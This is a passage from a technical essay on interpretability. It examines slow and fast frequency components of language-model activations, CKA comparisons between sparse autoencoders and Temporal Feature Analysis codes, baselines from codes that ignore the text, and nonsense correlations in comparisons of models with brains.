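A fixed band either keeps a frequency or removes it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead gave each frequency a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights together with the probe. For topics, the learned filter kept only the lowest frequencies, and the probe's accuracy was 72.1 percent. For parts of speech, the filter gave more weight to high frequencies but also kept many lower ones, and accuracy was 95.9 percent, about five points higher than with the high band alone.

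They then trained filters for seven tasks in six languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. Filtering helped most when the answer depended on a whole passage. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 44.1 to 56.3 percent, but accuracy at identifying parts of speech rose only from 92.4 to 92.5 percent. The filters for a given task were very similar in all six languages. None of the filters fully excluded low frequencies, even for tasks about single words.

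Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the probe needs some context from the rest of the sentence for difficult cases. They mention lists of nouns and strings of numbers, where one part of speech continues for several tokens. There may also be a simpler reason. A feature that is active on a single token contains all frequencies equally, as the first-token spikes did. The high band, with 382 of the 512 frequencies, therefore has only about three quarters of that feature's energy (the sum of its squared values). Some of the low frequencies that the filters kept may belong to individual words rather than to slowly changing context.

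### Where to put the cut-off

Splitting activations into two parts requires a cutoff between slow and fast. One option is a fixed period, which has the same meaning in every text. In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used eight fixed bands, from 2–4 words up to more than 256, to compare BERT's activations with brain scans of nine people who read and listened to the same stories. They avoided narrower bands because a narrow filter lets through more of the frequencies outside its band.

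Chen and colleagues gave BERT the stories one sentence at a time, so it couldn't use earlier sentences. The activations still had components with periods of hundreds of words, because a story about a flood, for example, keeps returning to similar words and events. A model's activations can therefore have a large slow part even if the model doesn't keep track of the topic.

Another option is to split at the midpoint of the frequency range, as *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does to measure how smoothly learned features change. The highest frequency is half a cycle per token, so the midpoint is a quarter of a cycle per token, or a period of four tokens. Anything that alternates from sentence to sentence then counts mostly as slow.

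A third option is to give both parts equal energy, as Lubana and colleagues did. Neither part is then much weaker than the other, but the cut-off depends on the data. Suppose each value of a feature is ρ times the value before it plus fresh random noise, so that neighboring tokens have a correlation of ρ. The frequency f that divides the energy equally satisfies

tan(πf) = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

| Correlation between neighboring tokens | Period at the equal-energy cut-off |
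|---|---|
| 0 | 4 tokens |
| 0.5 | 10 tokens |
| 0.9 | 60 tokens |
| 0.99 | 625 tokens |

With a correlation of 0.9, a feature that alternates between 20-token sentences counts mostly as fast, because its period of 40 tokens is shorter than the cut-off. *FreqKV* (2025), a method for compressing the values that a language model stores while reading, relies on the energy of text signals being concentrated at low frequencies. If that is true of the activations under study, the equal-energy cut-off will be at a long period and the "fast" part will contain much more than the current word. A paper that uses this kind of cut-off should report its period in tokens, because the period can differ greatly between layers or texts.

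Means and spikes can also move the cut-off. If a feature's mean is as large as its standard deviation, the constant wave alone has half of the energy. If the mean is larger, no cut-off can make the two parts equal, and the closest one puts only the constant in the slow part. Centering then removes the slow part, leaving nothing to compare. Ignoring the constant when choosing the cut-off avoids this. A huge first-token spike adds equal energy at every frequency, which pulls the cut-off the other way, towards a period of four tokens.

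### Edge effects

The ordinary Fourier transform treats a text as a loop. If a feature is high at the start and low at the end, the loop contains a jump that isn't in the text, and reproducing that jump takes high-frequency waves. The cosine transform treats the text as if its mirror image came after it, so the last value is followed by a copy of itself. MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* notes that the mirrored signal has no jump at the edges, although its slope can still change abruptly there.

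The mixed feature from the four-token example, (3, 1, −1, −3), falls by the same amount at every step. Keeping periods of at least four tokens in the slow part gives these results:

| Transform | Slow part | Fast part | Energy in fast part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 20% |
| Cosine | (2.91, 1.21, −1.21, −2.91) | (0.09, −0.21, 0.21, −0.09) | 0.5% |

The Fourier transform recovers the two components we used to build this feature, but it would also find them in a feature that was simply declining. Four values are too few to distinguish the two cases. In a long text, a steady decline is usually the better description, and when it is, the Fourier result is misleading.

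Suppose a feature falls steadily from 1 to −1 over 1,000 tokens as the text moves from one topic to another, and the slow part contains periods of at least 100 tokens. With the Fourier transform, the fast part gets 5.8 percent of the energy, most of it near the ends of the text, and the slow part at the first token is about 0 instead of 1. With the cosine transform, the fast part gets about 0.002 percent of the energy, and the slow part at the first token is 0.98. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding mirrored copies of the activations to both ends before filtering.

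The cosine transform doesn't help with jumps inside the text. If the topic switches abruptly halfway through, about 2 percent of the energy goes into the fast part, mostly around the switch. A sharp cut-off also leaves ripples on both sides. Smoother filters reduce the ripples, as Tamkin and colleagues note, but they don't completely block the unwanted frequencies.

### Why the two parts have a CKA score of zero

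With a sharp cut-off, the slow and fast parts of the same activations always have a linear CKA of exactly zero. Let S be the slow part and F the fast part, each with one row per token. The numerator of linear CKA is ‖SᵀF‖², and each entry of SᵀF is the dot product of a column of S and a column of F.

Every column of S is a weighted sum of the waves up to the cut-off, and every column of F is a weighted sum of the waves above it. *The Discrete Cosine Transform* (Strang, 1999) proves that the dot product of two different cosine waves is zero, so the dot product of any column of S with any column of F is also zero. This remains true after centering, which removes the constant wave from S and leaves F unchanged because the waves in F already have a mean of zero. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is the score, provided that neither S nor F is all zeros after centering.

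In the Fourier row of the table, for example, the dot product of the two parts is 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The result also holds for several texts together if each one goes through the filter separately.

The two parts of any activations score zero with each other, so that score is no evidence that a model keeps topics and words separate. The zero score does make the parts useful as references, because a code identical to the slow part would score 1 with it and 0 with the fast part. We can't infer from this what a code that ignores the text would score.

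The two parts can also be related in ways that linear CKA doesn't measure. A feature might vary strongly from word to word in passages about the flood and hardly at all in passages about football. The size of its fast swings would then indicate the topic, even though the dot product of those swings with any slow feature would still be zero.

Changing the data after filtering can make the score nonzero. If we drop the first token from the Fourier parts in the table, they become (2, −2, −2) and (−1, 1, −1), and their score after centering is 0.25. In a long text, dropping one ordinary token would have a much smaller effect. The cosine kernel that Lubana and colleagues used rescales each token after filtering, so it doesn't guarantee a score of zero. Smoother filters don't guarantee it either, because they put some frequencies in both parts. Debiased CKA is usually below zero, as it was for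 the slow and fast features in the four-token example.

### Losing the slowest content

At index 0, the cosine in the transform is 1 for every token, so f(0) is the sum of the feature's values, or N times their mean. Centering within a single text sets this weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which is why it can remove the text's overall topic.

This can be a large loss. In the probing results, the low band, which consisted of the constant and one half-wave, gave 71.2 percent accuracy on topics, while the next band gave only 18.4 percent.

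Content that is nearly constant disappears too. For a wave with period P in an excerpt of N tokens, centering leaves on average

1 − (sin(πN/P) / (πN/P))²

of the wave's energy. With a period of 1,000 tokens, this is 60 percent for an excerpt of 500 tokens, 19 percent for 250 and only 3 percent for 100. An analyst who cuts texts into short excerpts and centers each one can remove most of the slow content without ever applying a filter.

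Centering across several texts keeps the differences between them, and these can dominate the CKA score. Suppose a feature averages 3 in one text and −3 in another of the same length, and follows a slow wave with a variance of 1 within each text. After centering across both, the difference between the texts accounts for nine tenths of the variance. A code that only identified the text would have a CKA score of 0.9 with this feature.

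More tokens from the same texts wouldn't make the comparison between topics more reliable. Twenty texts provide only twenty values of anything that stays constant within each text, even if they contain 100,000 tokens. Reporting two scores, one with activations centered within each text and one with them centered across all texts, would show how much of the agreement comes from differences between texts.

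## Comparing learned codes with slow and fast activations

An SAE encodes every token separately, although a token's activations depend heavily on the text before it. Lubana and colleagues argued that SAEs therefore capture mainly what is new at each token, and they designed a method, Temporal Feature Analysis, that separates what the context predicts from what it doesn't. To test their claim about SAEs, they filtered the activations of a small language model into slow and fast parts and used CKA to check which codes resemble each part.

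The ICLR 2026 version of the paper calls the method Temporal SAE, but this is a different method from the T-SAE in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, which trains some features to stay similar on adjacent tokens.

### What an SAE assumes about time

An SAE's training objective adds up a squared error and a sparsity penalty over all tokens. Statisticians can read such a sum as a search for the most probable codes. The squared error corresponds to the probability of the activations given the codes. The penalty corresponds to a prior, which is the probability of the codes before anyone has seen the activations. Because probabilities multiply where penalties add, the prior for a text of T tokens is

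P(z₁, ..., z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × ... × exp(−λR(z_T)).

The prior has one factor per token, all of the same form, so it treats the tokens as independent, and the expected number of active features is about the same at the start of a text as at the end. Under this prior, fifty tokens about a flood don't make a flood feature more likely at the next token. Shuffling the tokens would not change the SAE's loss.

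Real activations don't fit these assumptions. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, Lubana and colleagues found that the activations' effective dimension grows with position in the text. The similarity between tokens a fixed distance apart also depends on where they are in the text. They also found that up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activations lies in the space spanned by the activations of a preceding 500-token context.

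The last figure doesn't mean that the context predicts 80 percent of the variance, because a projection fits its weights for the earlier tokens to the same activations it reproduces. Even 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would contain about 22 percent of the variance on average. When the researchers trained only the context-based half of their method, it explained 29 percent of the variance on simple stories and 40 percent on web text.

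An SAE's codes can depend on each other across tokens even if its prior treats them as independent. The language model has already mixed context into each token's activations, so an SAE that receives one token at a time can still activate a flood feature throughout a passage about a flood, although the training objective gives it no extra reward for doing so. We therefore need to measure how much slow content an SAE captures.

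Lubana and colleagues also give a geometric reason why an SAE's code might have a lower CKA score with the slow part of the activations. Suppose the activations move gradually over a curved surface as an event unfolds. Their proof shows that if the surface has at least as many dimensions as the SAE can have active features, an accurate SAE must assign different sets of features to some nearby points. Two tokens with nearly the same activations could then have very different codes. The proof doesn't establish how different the sets are, though. If only one active feature in fifty changed, the score would barely fall.

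### Predictive and novel codes

Temporal Feature Analysis uses a dictionary D, as an SAE does, but gives each token two codes:

1. A linear map followed by a ReLU turns the activations of the current token and all earlier ones into vectors with one value per dictionary feature.
2. An attention layer compares the current token's vector with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones in a weighted average. The result is the predictive code, z_p.
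3. Multiplying this code by the dictionary gives the predictable part of the activations, Dz_p. Subtracting it from the activations x leaves a remainder.
4. An ordinary SAE encoder turns the remainder into the novel code, z_n = σ(Dᵀ(x − Dz_p)), where σ keeps only the largest values.

The reconstruction is D(z_p + z_n), and training minimizes its squared error plus a sparsity penalty on the novel code alone. The predictive code can have any number of active features and can be correlated from one token to the next. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume the novel code is independent over time.

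For example, suppose each token has a topic value, which is 1 for flood and −1 for football, and a word value that alternates between 1 and −1. In the middle of the flood passage, an equally weighted average over the last ten tokens is (1, 0), because the topic value stays at 1 and the word values cancel. The remainder is (0, 1) or (0, −1), which is just the word value. When the text switches to football, the average is still (1, 0) but the new token is (−1, 1), so the remainder is (−2, 1). So the novel code has to represent sudden changes of topic as well as words.

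A predictable signal can still change quickly. The attention layer receives the current token and could give all its weight to earlier tokens with the same word value. The average would then be (1, 1) or (1, −1), so the predictive code would include the fast alternation and nothing would be left over. The design makes the predictive code likely to resemble the slow part, because an average over many earlier tokens usually changes slowly, but it doesn't guarantee this.

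The researchers trained this method and three standard SAEs on Gemma's activations on a billion tokens. The three were the ReLU SAE, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values at each token, and the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps that number only on average. On simple stories, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 73 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, 71 for TopK and 60 for ReLU, so separating the two codes did not make the reconstruction worse.

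On stories, the predictive part of the reconstruction accounts for 76 percent of its norm but alone explains only 11 percent of the variance, while the novel part alone explains 64 percent. This suggests that much of the predictive part is nearly the same at every token, in which case centering would remove that portion before the CKA comparison.

The two codes also learn to use mostly separate features, although training doesn't require it. Lubana and colleagues found that about 2,000 features are used mainly by the predictive code and about 8,000 mainly by the novel one. At any token, the predictive code has many active features, but they vary together. Its effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions a code uses, is 20 to 30, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel code.

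### The slow and fast scores

For the CKA comparison, Lubana and colleagues used stories of up to 100 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They applied a Fourier transform along the tokens of each story and split the frequencies at 0.1 times the Nyquist limit, which corresponds to a period of 20 tokens.

In a 100-token story, the slow part consists of the constant and five waves, with periods of 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 tokens. The fast part consists of the other 45 waves. One of the stories has eight sentences of about eleven tokens each, so a feature that alternates from sentence to sentence has a period of about 22 tokens and counts as slow. The story's overall subject is in the constant, which centering within a single story removes. "Slow" in this experiment therefore mostly refers to events and sentences within a story, not topics that distinguish one story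 from another.

They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens in the slow part, in the fast part and in each code, and used CKA to compare the resulting kernel matrices. The last column of the table is calculated from their CKA scores.

| Code | Score with slow | Score with fast | Sum of the squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
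| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Predictive code | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The Temporal Feature Analysis code for predictable content scores 0.75 with the slow part of the activations, and its code for new content scores 0.75 with the fast part. Each scores less than 0.2 with the other part, so in these stories the predictable content is mostly slow and the new content mostly fast.

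The standard SAEs lean towards the fast part, but they also reflect slow content to some degree, since their scores with the slow part are nearly twice the novel code's. Lubana and colleagues write that SAEs "primarily" capture the fast part, which fits the table. Their stronger claim, that SAEs cannot capture the longer-range dependencies needed for narrative text, doesn't follow from a score of 0.35.

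The squared scores help show how much of each code the slow and fast parts account for. With dot products, the two parts' kernel matrices are at right angles because their linear CKA is zero. The squares of a code's two scores therefore can't add up to more than 1, just as the squared cosines between an arrow and two perpendicular axes can't. If a code scores equally with both parts, each score can be at most 0.71. This limit is only approximate here because cosine kernels don't keep the right angle exactly. For the standard SAEs, the squares add up to just over 0.4, so more than half of their pattern of similarities, measured this way, matches neither part.

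A code can have a low score even if it contains the slow information. As in the example with k unrelated features, an SAE could have a feature that follows an event perfectly and still score 0.35 with the slow part, because thousands of other features also make tokens differ. The predictive code uses only 20 to 30 directions, so fewer unrelated directions can lower its score.

The higher score with the fast part also needs a baseline for comparison. The fast part has nine times as many waves as the slow part, so even a code unrelated to the story might score higher with it.

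### Details that could change the scores

The paper describes the cut-off in two ways. The main text places it where the energy below equals the energy above, while the appendix sets it at 0.1 and says the slow part has about half of the signal's norm. If "norm" means length rather than squared length, the slow part has only about a quarter of the energy. Either figure could also include the constant, in which case the slow part is weaker still after centering, although CKA and the cosine kernel both ignore overall size.

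Centering could matter more, and Lubana and colleagues don't state whether they centered the kernel matrices before comparing them. CKA includes this step by definition, but some software leaves it to the user. Only the slow part contains the constant, so skipping this step would favor a match between the slow part and any code with a large constant component, such as the predictive code.

To see how much centering could matter, suppose that half of each token's squared length in two representations comes from a constant direction, and the rest is spread over six directions that are unrelated between the two. For 100 tokens, the cosine tables score about 0.86 without centering and about 0.06 with it. If the published scores came from uncentered tables, the predictive code's 0.75 would be much weaker evidence.

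The paper also doesn't specify whether the scores are biased or debiased, which can make a large difference with 100 tokens or fewer. It gives no range of scores across stories. Anyone building on the table should first check the estimator and the centering in the released code.

The description of the experiment doesn't mention dropping the first token, whose activations can be a thousand times as long as those of other tokens, but the scores suggest that the data contained no spike of that size. The filter would have spread such a spike along the whole story. Because the slow and fast parts must add up to the original activations, the spike's traces in the two parts would have been equal and opposite at every later token. The cosine between two later tokens would then have been almost the same in both parts, and every code would have had similar scores with both. Instead, the scores were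 as different as 0.75 and 0.18.

### Spectra and paths

Lubana and colleagues also compared the eigenvalues of the kernel matrices. The predictive code's eigenvalues fall off much like the slow part's, while those of the novel code and the standard SAEs look more like the fast part's.

The eigenvalue plot is weaker evidence than the CKA scores because eigenvalues don't show which tokens resemble each other. In the four-token example, the slow and fast features have identical spectra, with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 4, yet their CKA score is 0. The slow part of a 100-token story also has at most 11 nonzero eigenvalues, since it consists of a constant and five waves with two adjustable weights per wave. Any code that uses few directions will have a similar plot.

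Another test follows a code from token to token as a path through space. The researchers drew the paths with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional points that tries to keep close neighbors together. They also calculated the paths' tortuosity, which is low for a smooth path and high for one that keeps turning. Lubana and colleagues give these values for the story about the baby and for a conversation between a user and a chatbot:

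| Representation | Story | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 76.9 | 24.8 |
| ReLU SAE | 108.6 | 32.2 |
| TopK SAE | 86.9 | 29.1 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1,069 | 26.5 |
| Novel code | 98.2 | 30.0 |
| Predictive code | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The predictive code's path is far smoother than the others. In the story, the predictive code groups tokens from the same event, while the SAEs tend to group tokens by word, so that the story's many uses of "and" end up together. In a plot of 100 conversations from the Ultrachat dataset, the predictive code is also the only one that cleanly separates the user's tokens from the assistant's. The activations for this plot came from a version of Gemma trained for chat, although the researchers had trained all the codes on the original version.

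But the path of the activations themselves is about as jagged as that of most SAE codes. If an SAE's job is to describe the activations as they are, its high tortuosity isn't a fault. The smooth path shows only that one can extract a smooth component from the activations, not that the model's own path is smooth. The measure also seems unstable on single texts. TopK and BatchTopK have identical CKA scores, but in the story the tortuosity of one is twelve times that of the other.

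### Event boundaries

Stories with known event boundaries provide the most direct evidence that the predictive code follows events. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes and label the events in each. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens her laptop and starts writing a program to average their nightly counts. The researchers subtracted the mean from each code and calculated the average cosine similarity between tokens in the same event and between tokens in different events.

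In the predictive code, tokens from the same event were much more similar to each other than tokens from different events. The novel code and the standard SAEs generally showed low similarity between any two tokens. A chart of the predictive code's similarities has square blocks along the diagonal that line up with events and parts of events. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' features, has a page called *Temporal Feature Analysis* that draws such charts for any text a visitor enters.

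Distance could explain part of this result, because tokens in the same event are also closer together. If the predictive code were the average of the last 20 tokens, the codes for two tokens five places apart would have 15 of those tokens in common and be similar, even across an event boundary. A stricter test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some separated by a boundary.

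The sharp edges of the blocks suggest more than simple averaging. An even average over recent tokens would change gradually after a boundary, as old tokens dropped out one by one. The attention layer's weights also form blocks that seem to match parts of events, so the layer may be drawing only on earlier tokens from the current event.

The blocks also remain when the input is noisy. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations before encoding them, which tends to switch off weakly active features. As the noise increased, the small blocks in the predictive code merged into larger ones. At high noise levels, the standard SAEs explained almost none of the variance in the original activations, while Temporal Feature Analysis lost accuracy more slowly. An average over many tokens should resist noise because independent errors partly cancel.

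A further test used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 of these and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged each code over the subject, the verb and the object, then measured how similar the averages were. These similarities were almost the same for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences with the predictive code, but differed greatly with the SAE codes. When the researchers grouped the words of a sentence by similarity, the groups matched the correct reading with the predictive code and the misleading one with the SAE codes.

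That result concerns grammar more than speed. It may also have a mechanical explanation. The predictive code for "the boat" is an average over earlier tokens that include the verb, and this averaging could link the verb to its object without any analysis of the sentence.

### Layers and other models

All the CKA scores come from one layer of one model, but the paper is inconsistent about which layer. Its description of the experiments gives layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, while its appendix gives layer 12 for Gemma and layer 15 for Llama. The paper's link to the online demonstration for Gemma also points to layer 12, and Neuronpedia lists layer 15 for Llama. The scores therefore most likely come from layer 12, about halfway through Gemma.

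The layer matters because the method behaved differently deeper in Llama. At layer 26, about 81 percent of the way through, the novel part gradually came to explain most of the activations. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a model drops some of its context in its last layers, where it has to predict the next token, and that the assumptions behind standard SAEs might therefore suit deep layers well. Comparing slow and fast scores across several layers of the same model would test this idea.

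The Llama spectra, paths and event blocks looked similar to Gemma's, but the researchers had not finished training the Llama SAEs, so the results are not yet a full replication. The researchers present them only as an impression of whether the trends carry over.

The new method's training can also go wrong. The predictive and novel codes compete to explain the same activations, and the novel code learns faster at first because reconstructing a token is easier than predicting it. In successful runs, the predictive code later came to explain most of the activations. In some other runs, the novel code suddenly became dominant again and the predictive code contributed almost nothing. This was rare with Gemma but common with Llama until the researchers switched the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK. Two runs of the same method could therefore give very different slow and fast scores.

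The standard SAEs may vary as well. The researchers first tried SAEs that others had trained, but the results differed so much between sources that they trained their own. This made the comparison fairer because all the codes were trained on the same data. The scores of 0.35 and 0.54 therefore describe these particular SAEs, and another TopK SAE for the same model might score differently.

### Changing the model's predictions

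A high CKA score doesn't show that a language model uses the slow content in a code. Lubana and colleagues tested whether a model does, with a task in which the context supplies all the structure. They placed nine common words on a three-by-three grid and generated a text of 500 words by stepping at random from each word to a neighboring one. After enough of this text, Gemma mostly predicts the current word's neighbors on the grid, although it can't have seen the grid in training.

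When the researchers plotted the codes in two dimensions, the predictive code clearly showed the grid, while the novel code and the SAEs showed it only partly. They then replaced the last token's position in this plot with another word's and checked whether the model began to predict that word's neighbors. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictive code.

The main text reports that no other code allowed such edits, but the appendix adds that two of the four words also responded to edits of the novel code. Editing therefore worked for four words with the predictive code and two with the novel code, while five words responded to neither. The grid is also an unusual context because the current position on it changes with every word and only the grid itself stays the same, so the test provides little evidence about the events and sentences behind the slow scores.

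*Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) later tested what the features from methods of this kind can detect or change. It introduces temporal crosscoders, which learn features that extend across several tokens, and a set of tests called TempBench. The crosscoders did better than standard methods and other temporal methods on the two artificial tasks and on two of the four realistic ones. They detected backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, at a 40 percent higher rate than standard SAEs, and were 15 percent more effective at causing it.

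## What codes that ignore the text would score

Even a code that ignores a story's text might get a CKA score as high as 0.75 with the slow part of the story's activations. We can calculate the scores for a few artificial codes by hand.

This section uses a 100-token text, linear kernels, and the same cut-off as Lubana and colleagues, a period of 20 tokens. The slow part has five waves, each with a sine and a cosine version, so after centering, every slow feature is a weighted sum of the same ten time courses. The fast part has the other 89. The results are reference points, not a re-analysis of the published table. That table used cosine kernels, so limits that are exact here are only approximate there.

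### An exact copy of the activations

One might expect a perfect copy of the activations to score 1 with both parts. That is impossible, because the two parts have a score of zero with each other. Let the centered activations be X = S + F, with S slow and F fast, and let C_s = SᵀS and C_f = FᵀF be their feature covariances (up to a constant factor). Since SᵀF is zero, XᵀS equals C_s, and XᵀX is C = C_s + C_f. The formula for linear CKA then gives

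CKA(X, S) = ‖C_s‖² / (‖C‖ · ‖C_s‖) = ‖C_s‖ / ‖C‖,

and the score with the fast part is ‖C_f‖ / ‖C‖.

Suppose the two parts have equal energy, with the slow part spread over two feature directions and the fast part over 50 others. The norms of C_s and C_f are then 1/√2 and 1/√50, or 0.71 and 0.14, and the norm of C is 0.72. The copy scores 0.98 with the slow part and 0.20 with the fast part, so it looks almost purely slow even though half of its energy is fast.

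In general, the slow score divided by the fast score is

(E_s / E_f) · √(d_f / d_s),

where E is the energy of each part and d its effective dimension. A part that uses few directions gets a higher score than one that spreads the same energy over many.

In the published table, the standard SAEs score about 0.35 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part, a ratio of 0.65. Whether the activations also score higher with the fast part depends on how much energy each part has, which the paper describes in two ways. If the energies are equal, an exact copy of the activations could have this ratio only if the fast part had an effective dimension of about four or less, which is unlikely for a signal made of 89 time courses. If the slow part has only a quarter of the energy, the fast part would need 3.8 times the slow part's effective dimension, which is quite plausible. The SAEs' higher score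 with the fast part would then simply reflect the activations.

The activations can't be weighted toward both timescales, so this doesn't explain why the predictive and novel codes score higher on opposite ones. It doesn't explain the size of the scores either. The two scores of an exact copy always add up to at least 1, because ‖C‖ can't exceed ‖C_s‖ + ‖C_f‖, while the two scores of each of the five published codes add up to between 0.89 and 0.94.

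### One feature for every token

A one-hot code gives each token its own feature, with the value 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. The code is the same for every text of 100 tokens. Its kernel matrix is the identity, because each token resembles only itself, and centering turns this matrix into H.

Let K be the centered kernel matrix of the slow or fast part. Multiplying K and H cell by cell and adding up the products gives the trace of K, and the length of H as a vector is √(n − 1). The score is therefore

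tr(K) / (‖K‖ · √(n − 1)) = √(d / (n − 1)),

where d is the effective dimension of the part in question.

The slow part has an effective dimension of at most 10 and the fast part of at most 89. With 100 tokens, the one-hot code can thus score up to √(10/99) = 0.32 with the slow part and √(89/99) = 0.95 with the fast part. The high score with the fast part makes the code appear to follow the current word closely, even though it contains no words. The slow limit is still 0.32 for stories of 40 or 60 tokens.

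A sparse code can come close to this, and its effective dimension matters more than its number of features. Shi and colleagues reduced every model's activations to 128 directions. In one family of models, this barely changed the correlation between model size and CKA measured relative to shuffled data. The correlation changed by 0.00 halfway through the models and by −0.07 at the last layer.

A one-hot code could easily get the novel code's scores of 0.19 and 0.75. It would get exactly these scores if the slow part had an effective dimension of 3.6 and the fast part had one of 56. The novel code also uses about 400 directions, which is more than 100 tokens can fill, so its kernel matrix may well be close to the identity. The novel code surely contains information about words, but its CKA scores alone don't show that.

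A one-hot code could also match the standard SAEs' score of 0.54 with the fast part. It couldn't quite match their scores of 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part, and it would fall far short of the predictive code's 0.75.

Debiasing removes this problem. Without the diagonal, the one-hot code's table contains only zeros, so its debiased score is undefined. A less extreme code, with independent random values at every token, has a debiased score of 0 on average, even with a slow target. If the published scores were debiased, this problem would not explain them.

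### Smooth codes

A smooth code can score 1 with the slow part even if it doesn't depend on the text. Suppose a code's ten features are the ten slow time courses, all equally large. These features depend only on a token's position, so they are the same whatever the text is about. By the same calculation as before, with 10 in place of n − 1, the code's score with the slow part is √(d/10), which is 1 if the slow part's energy is spread evenly over the ten time courses.

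A more realistic smooth code comes from averaging the one-hot code over recent tokens, which resembles what the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis does with its inputs. The table gives scores for two kinds of activations. In one, each part spreads its energy evenly over its time courses. In the other, the energy of a wave falls with the square of its frequency within each part, which gives effective dimensions of 4 and 26. (The calculation treats the text as a loop and assumes that many independent features follow each wave. For the exact copy, it also assumes equal energy in the two parts and separate feature directions.)

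| Code | Slow, even energy | Fast, even energy | Slow, falling energy | Fast, falling energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the activations | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| One-hot, averaged over 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| One-hot, averaged over 20 tokens | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Ten slow time courses | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

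The one-hot code averaged over ten tokens scores 0.75 and 0.17 with falling energy, close to the predictive code's published scores of 0.75 and 0.18. Agreement this close is partly luck, since it depends on the assumed energies and on linear kernels, but a code can get scores like these without using any information from the story.

Smooth codes with random content show the same effect. The approximation that Murphy and colleagues used for unrelated matrices contains the number of inputs, because independent features can vary in about that many ways. Slow features can vary in only ten ways, so for two unrelated sets of P₁ and P₂ slow features the expected score is about

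1 / √((1 + 11/P₁)(1 + 11/P₂)).

The next table compares this with features that take a new random value at every one of the 100 tokens.

| Features on each side | New value at every token, biased | New value at every token, debiased | Slow, biased | Slow, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Debiasing makes almost no difference to the slow features because neighboring tokens have nearly the same values. In the code made of ten slow time courses, a token's similarity to the next token is 98 percent of its similarity to itself, and its similarity to a token five places away is still 53 percent. Leaving out the diagonal of the similarity matrix therefore removes only one of several large entries in each row.

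The predictive code uses 20 to 30 directions. If it and the slow part each behaved like 25 independent slow features, they would score about 0.69 even if they were unrelated, and higher if both had most of their energy in the slowest waves. Smoothness could therefore explain the predictive code's slow score more easily than it could explain the others.

Smoothness can't explain the fast scores of the standard SAEs or the novel code, or the sharp edges of the predictive code's event blocks.

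### Unrelated signals that drift

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In 1926, Udny Yule described a "nonsense correlation" between mortality rates and the Church of England's share of marriages, both of which had changed slowly over the same years. More recently, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported as a joke that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recounts.

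The underlying property is autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with its own earlier values. Suppose two unrelated features each have a correlation of a between neighboring tokens, fading as aᵏ over k tokens. Their squared correlation across n tokens is then on average about

(1/n) · (1 + a²)/(1 − a²).

With 100 tokens and a = 0.9, the score is 0.095, about what ten independent tokens would give. For features without autocorrelation, 100 tokens give 0.01.

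Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated recordings of ten neurons over 200 trials, with firing rates that drifted slowly and at random. He tried to predict an unrelated behavior from them. When the behavior also drifted, the neurons appeared to predict it almost perfectly, and a standard significance test wrongly found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations because it treats every trial as independent.

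Testing the prediction on held-out trials didn't solve the problem. When Harris held out random trials, the neurons still seemed useful in every simulation, because the trials on either side of each held-out trial were nearly identical to it. They still seemed useful in 92 percent of simulations when he held out continuous blocks instead. A researcher who replaces CKA with a regression from codes to activations could make the same mistake.

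This has happened in comparisons of language models with the brain. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a code much like the smoothed one-hot code by blurring an identity matrix along the sequence within each passage or story. Nearby moments were therefore similar, and different passages had nothing in common. Many earlier studies had fitted a regression on randomly chosen sentences and tested it on others from the same passages. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure in a larger analysis of three sets of brain recordings, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that the blurred code, which ignores the text, predicted brain activity at least about as well as GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It also accounted for more than 80 percent of what GPT-2 XL explained in one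 data set, more than half in another and nearly all in the third.

When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the text-blind code's score fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but remained significantly above zero, so some of the match was real. The procedure also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the data set with short passages, early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best with randomly chosen sentences held out, while middle layers scored best with whole passages held out.

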